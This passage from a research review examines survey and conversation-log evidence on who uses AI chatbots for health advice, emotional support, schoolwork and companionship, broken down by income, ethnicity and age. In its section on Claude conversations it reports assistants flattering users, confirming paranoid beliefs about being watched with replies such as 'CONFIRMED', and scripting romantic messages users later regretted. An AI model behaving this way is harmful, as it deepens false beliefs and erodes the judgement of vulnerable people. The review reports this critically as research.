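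The difference in motive matters for over-reliance, because someone who can't afford a doctor may have nobody to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

The share of users who turn to AI because they lack access to care varies even more by age. KFF found that 38% of AI health users under 30 cited having no regular provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. For cost, the figures were 29% and 12%. Younger adults also tend to have lower incomes and less insurance, so the age and income differences partly overlap.

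It is unclear whether poorer users also ask more often. When KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults in May, 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier, and the rate was about three in ten across income groups. Pew found that lower-income adults were much less likely ever to use a chatbot for health, but its figures can't be combined with KFF's to estimate how often those users ask. In Pew's survey, 28% of lower-income adults ever used a chatbot for health, and monthly users can't outnumber people who ever use one, so the surveys must differ in what they counted or whom they reached. KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", which may have brought in other products, and found a fifth of its respondents through prepaid mobile phones.

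### Filling a gap in care or replacing it

A survey researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) says chatbots may help fill the gap between a growing mental health problem and a shortage of clinicians, provided their advice is sound. If they do, people who can't get care would use chatbots more than equally ill people who can, and would use them less after gaining access to a therapist. If chatbots replace care, people who already have a therapist would cancel appointments after they start confiding in a chatbot, while similar patients who don't confide in one would keep theirs. If the chatbot users also kept their appointments, the chatbot would be a supplement to care.

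KFF's insurance figures are the best evidence that people turn to AI because they lack care. Uninsured adults are about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about mental health. But they are no more likely to ask about physical health, even though they lack that care too. One possible reason is that insured people have more medical information to ask about. Nearly a fifth of adults had used AI to explain tests, lab results or diagnoses, which generally come from a doctor. The rates could therefore be equal even if uninsured people ask AI instead of a doctor and insured people ask it about what a doctor told them.

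Most people who seek mental health advice from AI have insurance. If a tenth of adults are uninsured, KFF's rates imply that they make up about a fifth of these users. Some of the other four-fifths may lack care too, since insurance doesn't guarantee a therapist with available appointments. But speed was the most common motive in KFF's poll. 65% of AI health users called quick information or support a major reason, more than three times the share who said the same about cost. In the same poll, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, a preference that cheaper care would not change.

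The online panel gives further reason to doubt that AI mainly serves people with no access to care. About 80% of its weekly AI users had seen a mental health professional at some time, compared with 65% of everyone else. After adjustment for symptoms and other characteristics, the odds of using AI were 2.1 times as high for people currently in counselling as for people who had never had any. People who have been to a therapist may be more willing to discuss their problems, including with software. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, which also covers young adults, found no significant relationship between monthly chatbot use and having recently spoken to a physician about mental health. That null result is weak evidence because the study's estimates are very imprecise. For example, its odds ratio for Black compared with White users is 5.45, with an interval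 from 1.44 to 20.66.

Evidence that people use AI in place of professionals is also mixed. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who had asked it about physical health said they followed up with a doctor. The mental health users who didn't follow up had not necessarily replaced a therapist with AI. Some may not have needed a professional, such as someone who wanted a breathing exercise before a job interview, and others may not have had a therapist to replace.

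Among adults under 30, 16% had asked AI about mental health and not followed up, more than twice the share among those aged 50 and over. The difference arises because more young people ask. Of the 28% of under-30s who had asked, about 57% did not follow up, almost exactly the figure for all ages. For physical health, the difference arises both because more young people ask and because fewer of those who ask follow up. About 58% of young users didn't see a doctor afterwards, compared with 42% of users overall.

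Ueda and colleagues asked about substitution more directly. Among the 511 weekly AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% said they had gone less often since they began using AI, 14% more often and 57% about as often. Among those still in treatment, more were going more often (26%) than less often (16%). Of the 145 people who reported going less, 118 were no longer in treatment. Some of those may have left therapy because of the assistant, but others may have recovered, moved or lost their insurance. The figures for current patients can't rule out substitution, because they exclude anyone who replaced therapy completely.

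Heavy users were twice as likely as other users to report seeing professionals less often (51% against 24%), although there were only 83 heavy users. There was no steady pattern by income. The share reporting a decline was 25% among people earning under $40,000, peaked at 34% between $75,000 and $124,999, and was 22% above that. Black and Hispanic users (31% and 32%) were slightly more likely than White users (28%) to report a decline, but with 90 Black and 107 Hispanic respondents, these differences could easily be chance. Black users were also more likely than White users to report seeing professionals more often. So although Black and Hispanic adults turn to AI for mental health more than White adults do, the survey doesn't show that they give up more human care when they do.

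People's memories of their own appointments can't settle this question. A study that followed the same people over several years, using their medical records, could test whether they have fewer appointments after they start confiding in an assistant, and whether they ask AI less after they gain insurance.

Outside the United States, scarce care seems to encourage AI use even where patients don't pay for care directly. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites surveys in which 37% of British adults and 28% of Australian community members had used AI for mental health support. In Britain, where the public health service is free to patients, people often cited long waiting times as a reason. The brief attributes growing use in China partly to the cost of therapy, and in parts of Africa to shortages of professionals. It says that robust data do not yet exist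 and that many of its figures come from consumer and industry surveys, which, like the Word in Black survey, may exaggerate use.

### What users say about benefit

Most people who ask chatbots about their health find the answers satisfactory or helpful, but fewer than half rate them highly. KFF found that 85% of those who asked about mental health were at least somewhat satisfied, including 27% who were very satisfied. For physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied, including 19% who were very satisfied. In Pew's June survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful.

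Satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit when an assistant may be flattering its user. People who never follow up with a professional also have less chance to find out that an answer was wrong. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of students and the general public, cautions that users may find chatbots helpful without their mental health improving. Most of the psychology students surveyed would not recommend chatbots for that purpose, though their own experiences were mostly positive.

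The public as a whole is more sceptical than users are. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 39% of all adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. For depression the figures are 36% and 17%, and for stress 29% and 22%. Adults under 30, the age group most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, are especially negative about loneliness, with 49% seeing more hurt and 23% more help. Asian adults are the exception, with 37% seeing more help and 25% more hurt. Opinions differ little or not at all by income. The questions concern chatbot users in general, so a respondent could believe that chatbots are bad for lonely people and still find her own conversations with them comforting.

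Research on young people suggests that how much AI helps depends on what other support a person has. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people with mental health struggles use generative AI for support. According to Surgo Health, which conducted the research, those who turned to AI faced more barriers to professional care, including cost and not knowing that help existed. Many felt better for a short time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one of several kinds of support. AI may work less well on its own, but people with no other support may also have worse problems to begin with. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare young people who relied on AI alone with equally troubled young people who had neither a therapist nor a chatbot.

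## Surveys of teenagers and children

American teenagers from poorer homes are less likely than those from richer homes to use a chatbot at all, but nearly three times as likely to do most of their schoolwork with one. Black teenagers are more than twice as likely as White teenagers to use one for emotional support.

Both findings come from Pew Research Center, which surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports how many teenagers use chatbots and which ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what teenagers use chatbots for and what their parents think. Dashes in the table mark figures that neither report gives.

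| Group | Any use | Daily use | Emotional support or advice | All or most schoolwork | Extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | Respondents | Margin of error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 64% | about 3 in 10 | 12% | 10% | 26% | 1,458 | ±3.3 |
| White | 58% | 22% | 8% | 6% | 22% | 536 | ±4.9 |
| Black | 69% | 35% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 279 | ±7.8 |
| Hispanic | 68% | 33% | 13% | 16% | 32% | 492 | ±6.1 |
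| Household income under $30,000 | 56% | – | – | 20% | – | 300 | ±7.9 |
| $30,000–$74,999 | 60% | – | – | 15% | – | 431 | ±5.9 |
| $75,000 and over | 66% | – | – | 7% | – | 727 | ±4.2 |

Black and Hispanic teenagers have significantly higher rates than White teenagers on any AI use, daily use and the two schoolwork measures, and don't differ significantly from each other. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that Black teenagers are more likely than either other group to use AI for emotional support. Hispanic teenagers' 5-point lead over White teenagers on this measure is about as large as its margin of error, so it could be due to chance. For schoolwork, the two lower income groups have statistically similar rates, and the highest income group has a lower rate than both. For any use, only the lowest and highest income groups differ.

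Pew surveyed too few Asian teenagers to report their results separately, which is a serious gap given how much Asian adults use chatbots. The overall response rate was 1.2%, even lower than in Pew's adult survey, and more than a fifth of eligible parents did not let Pew contact their teenager. If those parents also restrict their teenagers' chatbot use, the survey overstates how much teenagers use chatbots.

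### Schoolwork

Among teenagers who use chatbots, those from poorer homes use them more heavily, at least for schoolwork. Surveys of adults gave no sign of this pattern. In homes earning under $30,000, about 36% of teenage chatbot users do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (20% of teenagers in these homes divided by the 56% who use one), compared with about 11% in homes earning $75,000 or more.

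The ethnic gap also comes mostly from how heavily teenagers use chatbots once they start. Among Black teenagers, 60% have used one for schoolwork, compared with 49% of White teenagers, and the rest of the gap is in how much of their work they do with it:

Black teenagers: 60% use chatbots for schoolwork × 30% of those do all or most of it that way = 18%

White teenagers: 49% × 12% = 6%

Pew doesn't report chatbot use for schoolwork by income and ethnicity together, so the income gap and the ethnic gap could each partly reflect the other. A rough calculation suggests that income explains only a small part of the 12-point gap between Black and White teenagers. About 17% of teenagers in homes with incomes under $75,000 do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, 10 points more than in richer homes. If the share of teenagers in these lower-income homes were 30 points higher among Black than White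 teenagers, income would account for about 3 points (0.30 × 10) of the ethnic gap.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found a similar but smaller ethnic difference. The American non-profit, which rates media for families, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 29% of Hispanic, 23% of Black and 17% of White children used it for schoolwork every day. Weekly use for schoolwork was also more common among children who find it hard to stay focused on assignments, 56% of whom used AI at least that often, compared with 45% of the others.

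None of these questions distinguishes good use from bad. A student who asks a chatbot to explain each algebra problem before solving it could give Pew the same answer as one who copies every solution. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) comes closer. It reports that 70% of teenagers surveyed used AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those used it in ways that Common Sense Media classed as offloading critical thinking. Establishing whether they learn less as a result would take an experiment.

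### Emotional support

Age is one possible reason why Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots for emotional support more than White adults do, but it can't explain much of the difference among 13- to 17-year-olds. In that age group, about 30% of Black chatbot users have sought emotional support from one, compared with 14% of White users. These shares are almost the same as the adult figures of 31% and 15%. Among Hispanic users, the share is 19% for teenagers and 27% for adults. Age may well explain some of the gap between Hispanic and White adults, but probably not the gap between Black and White adults.

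Common Sense Media's results complicate Pew's finding that Black teenagers stand out. Among children who used AI, 37% of Black children had discussed "feelings or personal problems" with it, compared with 35% of White children and 45% of Hispanic children. The difference between Hispanic and White children was significant. With only about 170 Black children in the sample, the margin of error on the Black–White difference is around 12 points, so the survey could have missed a moderate gap. Pew's finding still needs repeating in a larger sample.

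Common Sense Media's survey found a clearer income difference. Among children who used AI, 49% of those in homes earning under $50,000 had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 35% in homes earning $50,000 to $100,000 and 28% in homes earning more. Overall AI use hardly varied with income, so the gap can't be due to poorer homes having fewer but keener users.

Estimates of how many children use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. A study by the research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a much higher figure. It covers more than 5,500 students in 21 schools and school districts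 enrolled in the foundation's mental health programmes.

| What counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot (McClain and colleagues) | Ages 13–17 | 12% |
| Seeking help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed (The Washington Times) | Ages 12–21 | 19% |
| Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI (Common Sense Media) | AI users aged 9–17 | 37% |
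| Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely (The Jed Foundation) | Middle and high school students | nearly 60% |

The last question could include a student who felt stressed and asked ChatGPT to check an essay. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify, a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He might not call that emotional support. The Jed Foundation's students also aren't nationally representative, because schools chose to join its programmes. Pew's figure is the most useful of the four for comparing groups, but it probably misses a good deal of reassurance-seeking that teenagers don't think of as support.

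Students who use AI when distressed report worse mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, than other students. The Jed Foundation's head of research told NPR that the direction of cause is unclear, and a psychologist who wasn't involved said early evidence from other studies supports both directions. Common Sense Media also found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never.

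### Companion products

The AI products teenagers use also vary with household income. Faverio and Sidoti found that 62% of teenagers in homes earning $75,000 or more use ChatGPT, compared with 52% in homes earning less. For Character.ai, the figures are 7% in the higher-income homes and 14% in the lower-income ones. Families have sued Character.ai's maker over teenagers' deaths.

| Group | ChatGPT | Character.ai |
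|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 48% | 15% |
| $30,000–$74,999 | 53% | 13% |
| $75,000 and over | 62% | 7% |
| White | 55% | 6% |
| Black | 65% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 59% | 10% |

A survey of overall chatbot use alone would therefore get the direction of the income gap wrong for Character.ai, which carries more risk of emotional dependence. The Character.ai figures represent roughly 100 teenagers with household incomes below $75,000 and 50 above that, enough to establish a difference but not to measure it precisely. Pew asked whether teenagers ever use the app, not how often. The company has since restricted the app, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Some of these teenagers have presumably moved to other products.

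Teenagers also use AI for companionship outside dedicated companion apps. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the California School Boards Association, summarises a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 75% of girls and 69% of boys had used an AI companion at least once. A third of respondents used one for social interaction or relationships, including 12% for emotional or mental health support. Pew found that only 9% of teenagers use Character.ai, so most of these "companions" must be something else, probably including general assistants such as ChatGPT.

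### Children under 13

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but many younger children use them anyway. Common Sense Media surveyed another 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 for *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, a report from its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published in October 2026. The share who had used a chatbot or companion rose from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. In their free time, 26% of children aged 9 to 12 and 47% of teenagers use AI at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before the survey spent about an hour with it, whatever their age.

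Most children don't seem very attached to AI. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 and 11% of teenage users said they enjoy it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen activity in the survey. When asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of children chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those under 13 and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. Four per cent is still a large number of children, and low enjoyment doesn't rule out dependence, since people can feel unable to stop doing things they no longer enjoy.

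### Parental oversight

Pew's survey suggests that poorer parents talk less with their teenagers about chatbots. In homes earning under $30,000, 43% of parents ever talk with their teenager about using them, compared with 56% in homes earning $75,000 or more. But Common Sense Media found the reverse when it asked children whether a parent had talked with them about using AI safely. In homes earning under $50,000, 60% said yes, compared with 50% in homes earning $100,000 or more. Black children were the most likely to report such a talk, at 69%.

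Both differences are statistically significant, but the surveys covered different ages and used different income bands, and one asked parents while the other asked children. They also asked about different kinds of conversation. A mother who discusses whether ChatGPT is good at French homework, for example, has talked about chatbots but not about safety. It is unsafe to conclude that poorer children get less guidance until a survey asks parents and children in the same homes both questions.

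Parents at all income levels underestimate their teenagers' chatbot use by similar amounts. In the lowest-income homes, 42% of parents believe their teenager uses chatbots, while 56% of teenagers say they do. In the highest-income homes, the figures are 54% and 66%.

Overall, 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and 58% would not. In homes earning under $30,000, 30% would be comfortable, compared with 16% in the middle income group and 18% in the top one. Black parents (27%) are also more accepting than White (17%) or Hispanic (18%) parents. Poorer parents are less comfortable than richer ones with their teenagers using chatbots to find information (67% against 83%) or for fun (55% against 73%), so they are not more permissive in general.

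Children often don't tell adults when something goes wrong with a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

### What could explain the gaps

Black and Hispanic teenagers may use chatbots more than White teenagers because they spend more time online. In Pew's survey, 55% of Black and 52% of Hispanic teenagers said they were online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teenagers. Michelle Faverio of Pew told TechCrunch, as quoted in Dataconomy, that it was "tough to speculate" about the reasons for the ethnic differences in chatbot use, but that they match other differences in teenagers' use of technology.

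As a rough check, the table puts the gaps on a common scale. It shows each group's odds (the share who do something divided by the share who don't) as a multiple of White teenagers' odds, calculated from Pew's percentages.

| | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Online almost constantly | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Use a chatbot daily | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Have sought emotional support from a chatbot | 3.1 | 1.7 |

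The gaps in use for schoolwork are about as large as the gaps in time online, so a general habit of doing things online could explain them. That explanation fits emotional support less well, because Hispanic teenagers are online almost as much as Black teenagers but are considerably less likely to seek support from a chatbot. These are comparisons of whole groups, and settling the question would require comparing individual teenagers who spend equal time online. Time online also can't fully explain the income differences, because poorer teenagers are online more (54% almost constantly in the lowest income group, against 35% in the highest) but are less likely to use chatbots at all.

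A second possibility is that some teenagers have fewer alternatives. Poorer parents may accept emotional support from chatbots because they can't afford a therapist, and a teenager whose parents can't pay for a tutor has more reason to ask ChatGPT about calculus. Surgo Health's finding that young people who turn to AI face barriers to care also fits this explanation, but it is based on few people. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that the survey interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, so the 12% who used AI for support number at most about 160.

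A shortage of trusted adults seems a poor explanation for Black children's use of chatbots. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would choose to talk to first about their feelings, 68% of Black children named a trusted adult, the highest share of any ethnic group. The question was about preference, though, and a child who would rather talk to a parent may still use a chatbot when that parent is at work. Loneliness made more difference to this choice. A chatbot was the first choice for 14% of children who often feel lonely, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never do. Embarrassment may matter too. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports that many young people ask chatbots for guidance after harmful experiences online, including sexual ones, which they might not want to describe to anyone they know.

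Black and Hispanic teenagers may also get more out of chatbots. Among teenagers who use them for schoolwork, about 63% of Black, 52% of Hispanic and 45% of White users call them extremely or very helpful. The difference between Black and White users is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Hispanic and White users could be. Black teenagers are also more confident in their ability to use chatbots. But Pew asked how helpful chatbots were for "completing" schoolwork, and teenagers who have a chatbot write the whole essay could also call it very helpful. High ratings could therefore reflect benefit or over-reliance.

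Common Sense Media tried to measure dependence directly by asking whether a month without AI would be hard, whether homework is difficult to start or finish without it, and whether AI sometimes seems to understand the child better than most people do. At least one of these applied to 34% of AI users in homes earning under $50,000 and 22% in homes earning $100,000 or more. The figures were higher for Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) children than for White children (26%), but not significantly. The three questions are not a clinical scale, and children who find homework hard without AI may just find homework hard in general. Income made little difference on the question closest to the usual meaning of dependence. Among the lower-income children, 22% said a month without AI would be hard, compared with 18% of the higher-income children, so most of the income gap must come from the questions about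 homework and feeling understood.

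## Observational studies of the heaviest users

Company records include the heavy users whom surveys mostly miss. In these records, only a small share of ChatGPT messages are about personal or emotional matters, and a minority of users accounts for much of the emotional use. The records contain almost nothing about income or ethnicity, so researchers can't use them to tell which groups that minority comes from. Surveys do cover such traits, and in them young people who use AI for companionship are lonelier than others, but this doesn't establish whether AI made them lonely.

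### How companies classify conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have studied millions of conversations without employees reading them. They use a language model to answer fixed questions about each conversation, such as whether the user's message relates to work, and the researchers see the totals.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers classified ChatGPT messages at OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. One model removed identifying details. Another assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context because a message such as "10 more" makes no sense alone. To check the results, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had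 agreed to share.

The sample excluded under-18s, logged-out users, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. If a woman asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband and then deletes the conversation, it isn't counted, so intimate use is probably somewhat more common than these records show.

Classification errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is emotionally attached to an assistant, and a classifier catches 80% of those users but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 999. The reported rate would be 0.18%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged users would not be attached. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough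 of the real cases.

### How common emotional conversations are

Of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled, 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection and another 0.4% were games and role play. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is about 50 million a day.

A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think that ranking is unrepresentative because it drew on online articles and sites such as Reddit and Quora. People have more reason to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. The 1.9% could be too low because each message gets only one category. A request for help with panic attacks might count as health and self-care, which also includes skincare routines.

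The records also suggest that young adults are heavier users than surveys imply. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, whereas in Pew's American survey, people in their thirties and forties were at least as likely as people under 30 to use a chatbot daily. Both could be true if young daily users of ChatGPT send far more messages than older ones, or if ChatGPT's users around the world are younger than American adults.

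### Concentration among heavy voice users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) followed individual users as well as counting conversations. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, expected speech to encourage emotional use, so they studied people who talk to ChatGPT aloud in its Advanced Voice Mode. Their "power users" had each been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day of the study, which began in late 2024. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

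The researchers wrote 25 yes-or-no questions for a language model to answer about each conversation. Five were broad, such as whether the user showed signs of loneliness or of depending on ChatGPT for emotional support. If the answer to a broad question was yes, the model also answered related narrower ones, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. The analysis covered more than three million conversations.

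Power users showed every emotional sign more often than the comparison group, and some signs, including pet names, more than twice as often. Most power users showed very few, though. Someone could qualify as a power user by practising Spanish aloud for three hours a day, without ever discussing feelings. Among the roughly 6,000 who mainly spoke English, most people showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. A given sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. The top tenth could be different people for each sign.

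Power users and the comparison group gave similar survey answers. Among the 4,076 respondents, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. Among the about 400 respondents who held most of their conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers measure something real. However, the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the intended respondents never saw the survey.

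Phang and colleagues also tracked how power users changed over about three months. Emotional signs held steady or fell in most of them and rose in a small group. This is some evidence that heavy use doesn't usually draw people in further. But people entered the power-user group on one of their heaviest days of use, and unusual days tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If people get more emotional on days when they talk more, the average level of emotional signs would have fallen even if nobody's habits had changed.

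These proportions probably overstate how emotional ChatGPT users are in general. In a separate comparison of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. The study also covered only English, while OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use another language.

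### From a small rate to a number of people

OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment dates from October 2025. ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from a Russian business news agency, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026. If the rate has not changed, that makes

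1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 people a week

The company counts accounts, and some people have two, so the number of people is somewhat lower. The rate may also have changed. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up earlier send more messages than later users, so the hundreds of millions who have joined since 2025 may be less attached on average. But people use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. In OpenAI's 2026 figures, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The total over a year would be larger than 1.8 million if different people show attachment in different weeks.

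The same October 2025 analysis found possible signs of attachment in 0.03% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of about 26 each. At that volume, attached users would send an average of roughly five messages a week with possible signs of attachment. Unless they send fewer messages than the average user, at least four-fifths of their messages show no such signs and could be about recipes or homework.

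OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion users, those rates would mean 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week respectively, with some overlap. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because any service with so many users will have many who are ill or suicidal, and some of them may have been helped by what they read.

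### Conversations that may weaken judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could weaken the user's judgement. They looked for three kinds: conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, those in which the user left moral judgements to the AI, and those in which the user let it make decisions that should reflect personal values. They call these forms of "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

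A small, fast model first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Finally, a model grouped similar conversations and described each group without identifying individual users.

The most common severe problem was potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The usual cause was flattery, where the assistant endorsed what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, users described being watched by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In another, people had Claude script their romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages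 Claude had written, and wrote "it wasn't me".

In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They regard both figures as lower bounds because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not come back to say so.

More than 95% of the ratings from Anthropic's classifier fell within one level of a human's, but this is a weaker check than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human on all but the severe cases, which matter most here. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, so the published rates could be a little low.

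Risk depended on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Two people can face different risks because they discuss different things. If the rate is 8% for relationships and 1% for everything else, the average risk per conversation is about 1.4% for someone who has 5% of her conversations about relationships and 3.1% for someone who has 30%. Black chatbot users in the United States are twice as likely as White users to have sought emotional support from a chatbot, so they could have more of the higher-risk conversations even if they were no more easily influenced. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare ethnic groups, so this is a guess.

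They also did not measure how concentrated severe conversations are among users. For privacy reasons, they analysed each conversation without linking it to the person who had it. If 76 of 100,000 conversations are severe, they could come from 76 people who had one each or from three people who have them every day. These possibilities call for very different responses. Phang and colleagues' results make some concentration likely.

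Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential to weaken judgement got a thumbs up more often than average, as one would expect if training on approval encourages flattery. Their share of the rated conversations also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers say this increase could reflect changes in who gives feedback or how much people trust AI, and they don't attribute it to any particular version of Claude.

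### Companion apps

Signs of over-reliance are much more common in conversations with companion chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.ai and Replika, after excluding those that were only role-play. Five people read the transcripts and labelled behaviour such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. About 12 transcripts (10.5%) showed visible signs of harm.

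These figures can't be compared directly with the companies' rates, because each study counted something different.

| What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and personal reflection (Chatterji and colleagues) | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% |
| Possible heightened attachment (OpenAI) | ChatGPT messages | 0.03% |
| Possible heightened attachment (OpenAI) | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.15% |
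| User in severe distress or otherwise severely vulnerable (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude conversations | about 0.3% |
| Severe potential for false beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Any behaviour linked to over-reliance (*From Reliance to Overreliance*) | Donated companion histories | 63.2% |
| Any visible harm from the relationship (*From Reliance to Overreliance*) | Donated companion histories | 10.5% |

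A donated history could contain months of messages, so a worrying remark has far more chances to appear in one than in a single conversation with Claude. Of 303 companion users in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their conversations, and people with something painful or embarrassing in theirs may well have refused. The donated histories averaged 439 messages, counting both sides, but the median was 47, so a few people supplied most of the material.

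### What the records contain about users

OpenAI's studies draw on several kinds of information about ChatGPT users, but none covers income, ethnicity or diagnosed illness.

| Trait | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Country | Account registration |
| Age | Users' own statements, grouped into bands of 5 to 7 years |
| Gender | Guessed from first names |
| Education and occupation | Public data matched to about 130,000 users |
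| Income, ethnicity, diagnosis | Not recorded |

The available data on users' age and gender are imperfect. Many children under 13 use chatbots despite the age limits, and any who claimed to be adults would count as adults. Names identify gender poorly in some countries, so OpenAI omits countries where it can't classify at least half of users. Still, among users with clearly gendered names, the share with masculine names fell from about 80% in the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 48% in June 2025, a change too large to be an artefact.

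Gender seems to matter little for what people talk about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later work with the same main title as OpenAI's study, compared the topics of men's and women's conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A few differences looked significant on their own, but none remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

A user's country is a poor proxy for their income. Use has grown fastest in countries that score lower on the UN's Human Development Index, but the new users may be the richest people there. Education is a better proxy, and Chatterji and colleagues found that educated users are more likely to use ChatGPT for work. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw individual education or job records. An outside company matched the records to ChatGPT accounts and released only totals for groups of at least 100 users. The same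 method could produce figures by income or ethnicity if suitable data existed.

Phang and colleagues list the lack of personal information as one reason for running a randomised trial alongside their analysis of ChatGPT's records.

### Loneliness and companionship

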